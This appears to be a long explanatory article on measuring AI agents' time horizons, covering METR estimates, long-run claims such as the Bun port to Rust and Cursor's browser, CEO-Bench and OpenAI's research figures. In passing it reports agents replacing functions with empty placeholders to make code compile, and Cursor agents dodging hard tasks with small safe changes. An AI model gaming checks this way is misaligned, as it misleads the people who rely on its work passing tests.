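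OpenAI made a similar claim two months later. In *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), it says it has seen the model work on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. The Decoder noted that OpenAI shared no details of this work either.

METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model in the 24-hour run, and estimated its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 30 minutes. A success curve drawn through these two estimates gives the model about a 14% chance of completing a task that takes a person 24 working hours. Someone who mistook the length of the run for the model's 50% horizon would expect it to complete half of such tasks.

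The two figures don't contradict each other. OpenAI reported how long some runs lasted, but not how many runs it had made or how many succeeded, while METR estimated how often the model succeeds. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, more than in any of its earlier evaluations, and found that the benefit beyond 5 million was modest, so longer runs would probably have made little difference on METR's tasks.

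OpenAI's page also promotes the model's efficiency. At medium reasoning effort, the model did better than its predecessor on SWE-bench Verified with 30% fewer reasoning tokens. Using fewer tokens makes runs shorter. If OpenAI's next model could finish the same 24-hour task in six hours, it would be better, but its run time would sound less impressive.

### Why developers report duration

Developers have a reason to report long runs, because earlier agents often could not sustain them. A long run eventually exceeds the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. Even before that point, agents tended to lose track of what they were doing. OpenAI describes the ability to keep working coherently as a basis for more general and reliable AI.

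GPT-5.1-Codex-Max handles the limit by compaction. When a run's history nearly fills the context window, the model condenses it to what seems most important and continues in a fresh window. OpenAI trained the model to do this repeatedly, so it can work through millions of tokens on one task. A 24-hour run that ends in a working program is evidence of real progress, because an agent could hardly finish a large job if every compaction lost the purpose of the work.

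A 24-hour run is evidence of an agent's ability only if it produces a working program, since an agent stuck in a loop can also run that long. Nor does such a run show that compaction makes an agent more capable on other tasks. METR's preliminary finding was that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did worse in both OpenAI's Codex harness and a simple harness with automatic compaction than in METR's usual harness. METR put the model's time horizon in Codex at less than an hour. Codex, the harness in which OpenAI offers long runs, therefore seems to have shortened the model's time horizon, although METR could not use exactly the same tasks for the comparison and suspects that Codex suits a different way of working.

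### A week on a web browser

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in agents, asked its agents to build a web browser from scratch. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that the agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files.

The week is the run time of the whole system. Lin's article mentions hundreds of agents working at once, and he later told the programmer Simon Willison that the number peaked at about 2,000 (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). If 2,000 agents had worked for the full week, they would have used 336,000 agent-hours, or about 38 years of continuous running. With 300 agents, the total would be about 50,000 agent-hours.

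No single agent had to stay coherent for the whole week either. Some agents planned the work and created tasks, and others each did one task and handed over the result. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Lin showed Willison one machine where a group of agents had been running for almost 46 hours. They had finished 232 tasks and were working on 111 more. Lin says the system still needs regular fresh starts because agents drift from the goal or fixate on one part of it. The project is therefore better evidence about dividing up work than about how long one agent can keep working.

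Cursor's earlier attempts show that many agent-hours can produce little progress. At first, all agents had equal status and reserved tasks in a shared file. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for each other. When Cursor removed the waiting, the agents avoided difficult tasks, made small, safe changes, and worked for long periods without progress.

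The final system ran without human help, and people could stop a run but not steer it. Its browser displayed GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN in a usable form, though a little slowly. It could not run JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because one agent had switched the feature off while others were still building it. In a trial reposted in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), Willison found Google's home page mostly correct, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge plus icon near one of them. Lin told Willison that he had built the browser to study how the agents worked together, not for everyday use.

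"From scratch" also needs qualifying, because the agents used outside code for parts of the page layout. Lin thinks they should perhaps have written some of it themselves, though he had never told them how much outside code they could use.

We can't assign a human time to this project, because nobody defined when the browser would be finished. A browser that displays simple pages takes far less work than one that competes with Chrome. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how a programmer built a browser with a single Codex agent in three days. It displays web pages and has 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million for Cursor's. The programmer steered the agent throughout, and nobody has compared the two browsers systematically, but a basic browser evidently doesn't require thousands of agents or a week of run time.

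The most useful result in Lin's article may be that a long-running agent made video rendering in one of Cursor's upcoming products 25 times faster, with code that Cursor accepted. The article doesn't give the duration of that run. Anyone at Cursor can check the speedup by timing the rendering, and it would be just as valuable if the agent had needed only an hour.

### Eleven days on Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives a much fuller account of a long run. Bun, the tool Jarred Sumner created for running and packaging JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig code. In May 2026, agents translated it into Rust, a language that automatically prevents many of the memory errors that had caused Bun to crash. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the model's reputation.

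Before the agents began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide, which they tried out on three files. Then the agents translated all 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the new version, two others reviewed it for mistakes, and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers saw only the code changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

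The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says the translation itself took about two days, but none of the new code worked at that point. The agents had to fix about 16,000 errors before the code would compile (turn into a program that a computer can run), and then make the program pass its tests. When the full test suite first ran, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 were still failing.

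Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days, reading their output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. Without this supervision, the result would probably have been a mess. Two minutes into the main translation, agents sharing the same folder began to undo each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, agents told to make the code compile replaced some functions with empty placeholders, and he had the reviewers reject such workarounds. The tests also crashed the machine several times.

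Bun's tests are an unusually good check on the result. They existed before the port, and because they are written in TypeScript, they work with both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux they make almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port, making it the main version of the code, only after it had passed all the tests on six platforms, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. The port still introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

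Sumner says that Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) found some support for this in his own copy of Claude Code, which contained the number of a Bun version that had not yet been officially released. Anthropic would be unlikely to rely on the port in a widely used product if the port often crashed.

### Why a short turn does not show low capability

People may also underestimate an agent because its runs are short. In Anthropic's timings of Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then declined somewhat, and Anthropic compares a value of about 42 minutes with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

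A turn can end early for many reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. Most requests are small. Claude Code also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. Experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, although they are more likely to let the agent act without approving each step. A four-hour repair could consist of ten short turns with a question or correction between each.

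Turns also take less time when extra agents share the work or the provider runs the model faster. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, produces output 2.5 times as fast.

The gap between five hours and 42 minutes could reflect a great deal of unused ability or none, depending on how fast the agent works. In the study of freelancers and agents described earlier, agents were about 8.5 times as fast as people. At that speed, Opus 4.5 would finish a task at its horizon in about 34 minutes, so the longest turns in Claude Code would already be long enough for the hardest tasks it can usually do. If it were only twice as fast as a person, the same task would take almost two and a half hours, much longer than those turns.

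Anthropic warns that the two figures are "not directly comparable", because METR tests models without human interaction or real consequences and because the five hours is human time. It still concludes that "together they suggest" people give models less freedom than the models could handle, a gap it calls a deployment overhang.

Anthropic's own data provide better evidence for an overhang, though they don't show how large the remaining overhang is. The longest turns lengthened smoothly over several model releases, whereas we would expect sudden jumps if their length depended on ability alone. Anthropic suggests that users came to trust the agent, gave it more ambitious tasks, or benefited from improvements to the product. Within the company, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.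 This suggests that people could give it more freedom without getting worse results, though Claude itself rated the tasks' difficulty and success.

Latent Space, a newsletter, calls the growth in turn length "directionally similar" to METR's chart. Both measures rose during those months, but they don't have to move together. The longest turns became shorter after mid-January, even though the models had not become less capable. Anthropic's explanation was that the number of users had doubled and that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more limited tasks at work.

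### What a simulated year costs and tests

Simulations cover even longer periods. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts agents in charge of NovaMind, a fictional software subscription company, for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the score is its cash at the end. An agent can set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large customers. It can also search the company's database and write programs to analyse the results.

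The run time of a simulated year depends on how the simulation works and what the agent chooses to do. In *Vending-Bench*, the vending machine simulation described earlier, a run usually takes 5 to 10 hours. If the model that reached day 222 took that long, a full year at the same pace would take roughly 8 to 16 hours. At the pace of the person who tried the simulation, the human time for a year would be about 27 hours, or about three and a half working days.

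The number of tokens varies just as much. If the model that reached day 222 used all 2,000 of its permitted messages, it would need about 3,300 for a year at the same rate. If it also had to read 10,000 tokens of history for each message, it would read 33 million tokens in total. *CEO-Bench* lets the agent take as many turns as it likes in each simulated week. Two agents could therefore both truthfully claim to have run a company for 500 days, even if one analysed the database for hours before changing a price and the other went straight to the next week.

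A program without any language model has lasted the full 500 simulated days. Chen and colleagues wrote a set of fixed rules for running NovaMind as a baseline, and it ended with more money than every model they tested. Lasting that long therefore does not require a capable AI, although most of the models failed to do it and often went bankrupt.

The long span is useful because it gives decisions time to have consequences. In *CEO-Bench*, research takes days or weeks to improve the product, customers pay on monthly or other billing cycles, and a drop in quality may only show up when customers later cancel. The agent can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer this from sales, complaints and simulated social media posts. Meanwhile, competitors improve and customers' preferences change, so an agent that sets good prices on day 10 may be losing money on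 day 300 unless it notices these changes.

*Vending-Bench* also tests whether an agent can keep a business going, but Chen and colleagues consider its decisions too narrow and its world too stable. They also object that a language model plays the suppliers and may reward an agent for unrealistic promises. In *CEO-Bench*, fixed rules determine almost every outcome, so an agent can't make a profit through persuasion alone.

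In the best of three runs per model, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than the starting $1 million. Even the strongest models did not consistently make a profit. Fable 5 kept adjusting its strategy until late in the run. Opus 4.8 tried many things early but became more passive once it had built up some cash. It had more customers than Fable 5 at one point, but midway through the simulation it had none. The simulated calendar keeps advancing even when a company has no customers, so simulated time can be idle too.

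### The facts a duration claim needs

We can learn little about an agent's capability from a claim about a long run unless we also know seven other facts. Of the four announcements, the one about the port of Bun comes closest to giving all seven.

| Fact | Error it helps to avoid | Port of Bun |
|---|---|---|
| Human time of the task | mistaking slow work for a long task | about 6,000 working hours, by Sumner's estimate |
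| Success test | counting a failed run as an achievement | existing test suite, passed on six platforms |
| Number of attempts | taking one lucky run as typical | one reported project |
| Interventions | crediting the agent with a person's work | three hours of preparation, then monitoring on most days |
| Parallel agents | crediting one agent with a team's work | about 64 at the peak |
| Tokens | mistaking higher spending for greater ability | 690 million written, about $165,000 in total |
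| Idle time | counting waiting as work | no total given |

Sumner estimated the human time at about a year for three engineers who knew the code well. Nobody timed such a team, but even if the estimate is ten times too high, the work would take 600 hours, far longer than any task in the suite METR used until the autumn of 2026.

METR counts only work that people can't easily split up. The work in this project was easy to split up, because the agents translated 1,448 files mostly one by one and then worked through lists of errors and failed tests in parallel, so the project does not give Fable 5 a time horizon of 600 hours. Sumner puts Fable 5 in the same class as Claude Mythos, and METR estimates a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A model with such a horizon can contribute to a project hundreds of times as long if someone divides the work well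 and good tests catch the mistakes.

At $165,000, the port cost about $27 per hour of human time, well below the $120 or more for the engineers in Ord's chart. That figure excludes Sumner's own work, for which he gives no total. If he spent ten hours a day on it, he worked 110 hours, less than 2% of the time he thinks the engineers would have needed. These hours are a better measure of his work than the number of interventions alone. METR (2026) warns that an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more human labour.

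Sumner writes that 64 agents ran for 11 days. If all of them had run the whole time, they would have used about 16,900 agent-hours, almost three for every hour of human time. Writing their 690 million tokens of output would take about 2,400 agent-hours, a seventh of that maximum, at about 80 tokens a second, the speed that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured for the later Fable 5.1. Reading, running tools, waiting and periods with fewer agents must account for the rest. Sumner says some of the waiting happened because he had forgotten to pay for faster disk access, and a single slow search could hold up the whole machine for minutes. In about a tenth of the hours between the first saved change and the last, no agent saved anything, although some may have been in the middle of longer jobs.

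The number of attempts is the hardest fact to interpret. Sumner did not expect the port to work when he began, and if he had given up after a week, he might never have written about it. Other teams may have tried similar ports and abandoned them without telling anyone. We would need to know about any such failures to estimate how often projects like this succeed.

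## From benchmark hours to weeks of real work

If a model has a time horizon of one working week, an employer can expect it to succeed about half the time on a week of her staff's work only if that work is like METR's tasks. Those tasks are mostly software and research problems that a skilled outsider can do alone from written instructions.

In 2025, when the best models had horizons of about an hour, Epoch AI warned against assuming that a model can do any real task shorter than its horizon. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people were still writing their own. This was partly because the horizon was measured on software tasks, and partly because many jobs need a success rate well above 50%. Real tasks are also hard to separate from the rest of a person's work. An AI model can write a polite reply to a job offer in seconds, but it has no information about whether the user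 wants the job.

### Other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, estimated horizons for other kinds of work from nine existing benchmarks. Many had only one overall published score per model, which isn't enough to fit a success curve. For these, METR assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as it does on METR's own tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce the score.

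| Kind of work | 50% horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, maths contests | 50 to more than 200 minutes | doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use through a screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | about as fast |
| Tesla's self-driving software | measured differently | doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | – |

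A model with a 100-minute horizon in software would have had a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes in computer use. Poor mouse control may explain part of the gap, since inaccurate clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined on the desktop benchmark OSWorld. Mouse control explains less of the poor results on WebArena, where agents could read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at a picture of it.

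These estimates are rough. For OSWorld, METR divided the length of human demonstrations by 0.72, the share of tasks that people completed. OSWorld also had no separate results for short and long tasks, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed steepness. Such errors could not eliminate a gap of 40 to 100 times, but they could easily change it by a factor of two.

METR put computer use about two years behind software, and agents have become much better at computer use since. In 2025, Epoch AI gave the best OSWorld score as 42.5%, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored 91% on a selection of the tasks. Software horizons have grown too, so the gap may remain. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra fully completes fewer than 75% of the tasks. If it completes about half, its horizon there is close to the median human time of 1.6 hours, about one twenty-fifth of a working week.

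Some work has no useful time horizon. Models correctly answered more than half of the questions they were given about hour-long videos, but the length of a video hardly affected their success. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones, although we would expect expensive jobs to take longer and therefore be harder. Kwa wrote in METR's list of limitations that he still didn't know why price made so little difference.

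Most occupations resemble METR's tasks less than freelance programming does. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and METR notes that its nine benchmarks hardly cover the skills these jobs need. A hospital could learn very little from a one-month horizon in software about which month-long jobs it could delegate to AI agents.

### When people grade the work

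A scoring program can check only what its author thought to test. The shop's reordering program might pass every test and still be too badly written for anyone to change next year. Holistic grading means judging whether the result as a whole is good enough to use. METR reports that agents' performance "drops substantially" under holistic grading, and that agents also did worse on the messier tasks in its original study.

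A horizon can shorten considerably when people reject even a moderate share of the solutions that pass the tests. If they accept only six in ten, an agent must pass the tests 83% of the time for half of its work to be acceptable. With a steepness of 1.15, an agent with a horizon of 40 hours reaches that rate on tasks of about 10 hours. With the flatter curve that the published figures imply for Claude Opus 4.5, the same agent reaches it on tasks of less than 3 hours. The six-in-ten acceptance rate is an assumption, although the maintainer of the NanoGPT speedrun would have accepted a similar share, 60%, of Claude Opus 4.8's speedup.

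Writing better benchmarks can't easily remove the difference between tests and human judgement. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that score well. This works best when a program can do the scoring. In METR's list, Kwa points out that any automatically scored task can also be used for training. A benchmark that doesn't overestimate real performance would therefore have to be more realistic than the tasks AI companies build for training, which he considers hard to achieve.

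### Other people and changing goals

METR's tasks also leave out most of the people involved in a month-long job. Witkin quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: none of the original tasks involve other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a mistake.

If the shop owner wanted a new ordering system within a month, the programmer would need to ask the suppliers how they accept orders and the staff how they count stock. In the second week, the owner might decide that the system should also handle returns. Lee describes this as typical of real workplaces, where goals may change during a project and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well. A benchmark can't easily include such changes, because two attempts would no longer be at the same task.

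This makes the longest horizons ambiguous. In METR's list, Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project if a manager gave it the usual feedback, or could do the person's job with no feedback at all. Kwa says there is no right answer, because METR's tasks involve no conversation with a person. An employer would need to know which reading applies, because they imply very different amounts of management.

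Cutting a project into short tasks doesn't avoid the problem either. If it did, an agent that could do every one-second task could in principle do everything, which Epoch AI calls absurd. Someone would have to choose the pieces, give each the context it needs, and work out which one caused a failure that showed up much later. The port of Bun divided well because the old program and its tests already settled most of those questions, but the shop's new ordering system has no old program or tests to work from.

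### Judgement without quick feedback

Some research decisions can't be checked for months. A team may not know whether it chose a good research direction until it has spent most of its budget. METR's November 2026 report by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks that involve such decisions, because automating AI research would require judgement as well as coding.

Newsroom America, summarising an account in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

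However, the models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while it had rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard without being one METR would want to use.

We can't easily convert these results into a time horizon. If none of the agents' evaluation designs is useful, we know only that their horizon for useful designs is shorter than the time a person needs to design an evaluation. Human graders are also less consistent than test programs, which makes small improvements hard to detect. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

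### OpenAI's record of its own research

OpenAI has measured how agents do on the work its own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a post from November 2026, gives these estimates of how often agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are well below what METR's horizons would suggest. On METR's tasks, a model with a 12-hour horizon should complete between 70% and 83% of three-hour tasks, depending on how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

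Agents' success depended more on the type of work than on its length. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. For broader categories of work from August to October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

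Both the human times and the success rates are estimates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post from September with the same main title, explains how the company produced its first set of figures. An AI agent classified the researchers' sessions, estimated how long a person would take for each task as a proxy for difficulty, and looked for evidence of whether the task had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. It changed its method for the November post, so we shouldn't combine the two sets of figures into one trend.

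Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably favours the agents, since success is easiest to confirm on the well-defined work they do best. The September figures also included successes that needed help. In the six months before that post, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote, so the figures mostly cover work whose purpose a person had already chosen.

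### Naam's case against the graphs

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these figures to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it are "badly misleading" about real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which had published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. He arrived at the OpenAI figure after raising it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

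METR has not measured the newest models at those companies on its original suite, so Naam estimated what its chart would predict for them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on the index. His predictions are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times the real figures. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

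Naam accepts that a large gap would soon close if real horizons doubled as fast as METR's, because a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings. His second claim therefore matters more. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicts, so the gap is widening.

Much of the gap in length could come from counting different people's time. METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled outsider, and in Kwa and colleagues' small experiment outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Naam mentions a difference of up to ten times, which would at most reduce his gap at OpenAI from 33 times to about 3. This explanation holds only if OpenAI's classifier estimated the time of a researcher who knows the project. If it estimated an outsider's time, the whole gap remains. An AI model's estimate of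 human time can also be wrong by a large factor, and nobody has published timed human work for these tasks.

The growth claim depends on the success rate. We can check this roughly by treating OpenAI's two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and drawing METR's type of success curve through each month's results:

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time to double |
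|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | about 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

The 50% time horizon of agents at OpenAI grew only a little more slowly than METR's recent trend, while their 80% horizon barely grew, as Naam argues. These estimates are uncertain, especially the last row, because two points are very few for a curve and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data. Still, the same results can support both a fast and a slow account of progress.

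Requests that no agent could fulfil might explain part of the difference. Suppose one request in ten is impossible, whatever its length. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent then has to succeed at 89% of the possible ones. With the October curve, this cuts the 80% horizon by about two thirds and the 50% horizon by less than 30%. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, and he says the uncertainty in the adjustment doesn't change any of his main conclusions much.

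The tasks may also have changed between March and October. The September post says that researchers have been delegating higher-level and longer work over time. If the three-hour tasks of October were vaguer than those of March, agents improved more than the success rates suggest. METR's tasks may instead overstate progress. Kwa says METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might within one or two years, which could favour the kinds of work where progress is fastest.

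In 2025, METR wrote that it didn't know how large the gap between benchmarks and real tasks was, or whether it was a constant factor or a difference in growth rate. If the factor is constant at 18, real work lags the benchmark by about four doublings, which is 15 to 21 months at a doubling every 3.6 to 5 months. If agents improve more slowly on real work than on the benchmark, the lag will grow, and forecasts of year-long tasks based on the benchmark will be further off each year. OpenAI's seven months of data aren't enough to tell which is the case.

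Naam has the stronger argument about delegation. An employer who can't check everything needs a success rate of 80% or more, and the available evidence suggests that agents reach that rate on tasks that take minutes. He also argues that AI progress in general is much slower than METR's chart suggests, but this argument is weaker because it relies on the success rate with the least data.

### From a horizon to a speedup

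An agent that completes a task still needs someone to describe the job and check the result. To convert a horizon into a speedup, Kwa says in METR's list, researchers would have to measure how people spend their time when they work with an agent. In the simplest case,

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{X}{p + w + c + m}$$

where *X* is the time a person needs for the task without AI. With AI, she spends *p* on writing instructions, *w* on waiting, *c* on checking and *m* on writing or repairing things by hand.

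Suppose a programmer needs eight hours to add a returns feature to the shop's program. She tries an agent, and then the same agent served twice as fast:

| | Without AI | With the agent | With the faster agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions | – | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Waiting | – | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Checking | – | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Writing and repairing by hand | 8 hours | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |
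| Total | 8 hours | 4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Speedup | 1 | 2 | 2.3 |

With the agent, the programmer finishes the eight-hour task in four hours, twice as fast as without it. The agent runs for one of those hours and she works for the other three. Doubling the agent's speed would save half an hour. Even an agent that answered instantly would leave her with three hours of work, a speedup of 2.7. If she can do something else during the original agent's one-hour run, she already spends only three hours of her own time on the feature, although it still takes four hours to arrive.

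All four times depend on the task's length and the agent's capability. Kwa therefore wants them measured for tasks of *X* hours with an AI that has a horizon of *Y* hours, for many values of both. Benchmarks in which agents work alone don't include these measurements, so he suggests using screen recordings or the logs of a code editor such as Cursor.

Fewer corrections may save little time if each one takes longer, as Kwa expects. If an older agent needs four corrections of 15 minutes each and a newer one needs two of 25, the total falls only from 60 minutes to 50. TechRadar reports that work at OpenAI that appears finished can contain errors that need substantial correction, so *c* and *m* can stay large even when the agent reports success.

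The speedup can also fall below 1. The summary *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers by 19% in a METR trial. At that rate, an eight-hour task would take about nine and a half hours. The best models of that period already had horizons of about an hour, so a horizon long enough for many everyday programming tasks did not guarantee that developers would save time. The models in that trial are now several generations old, so the 19% is not an estimate of how current agents affect a developer's speed.

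### Why the whole project speeds up less

Much of a project is work that no agent does. Suppose a new ordering system takes a programmer a month, or 167 working hours, of which 100 are programming and 67 are meetings, decisions and staff training. If agents double her programming speed, the project takes 117 hours, a speedup of 1.4. If programming took no time, the speedup would be only 2.5. Calendar time may shrink even less, because suppliers take just as long to answer emails.

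OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a larger share of its own researchers' effort and become the main limits on their progress. The supply of computing power may become a main limit too. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for each human workday. That figure counts agent-hours, so it doesn't mean that the researchers got four times as much done.

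They evidently still find the agents useful. OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power in one question and 40% of its staff in another. An agent that succeeds on its own at a third of day-long tasks can still save a lot of work, especially if someone notices its failures early. But the questions were hypothetical, and developers can misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

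The largest published estimate for a whole company is also modest next to the speed of individual runs. In a heavily redacted study from November 2026, METR claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. Naam reports that METR estimated Anthropic's internal index of model capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration, and left open how much came from AI.
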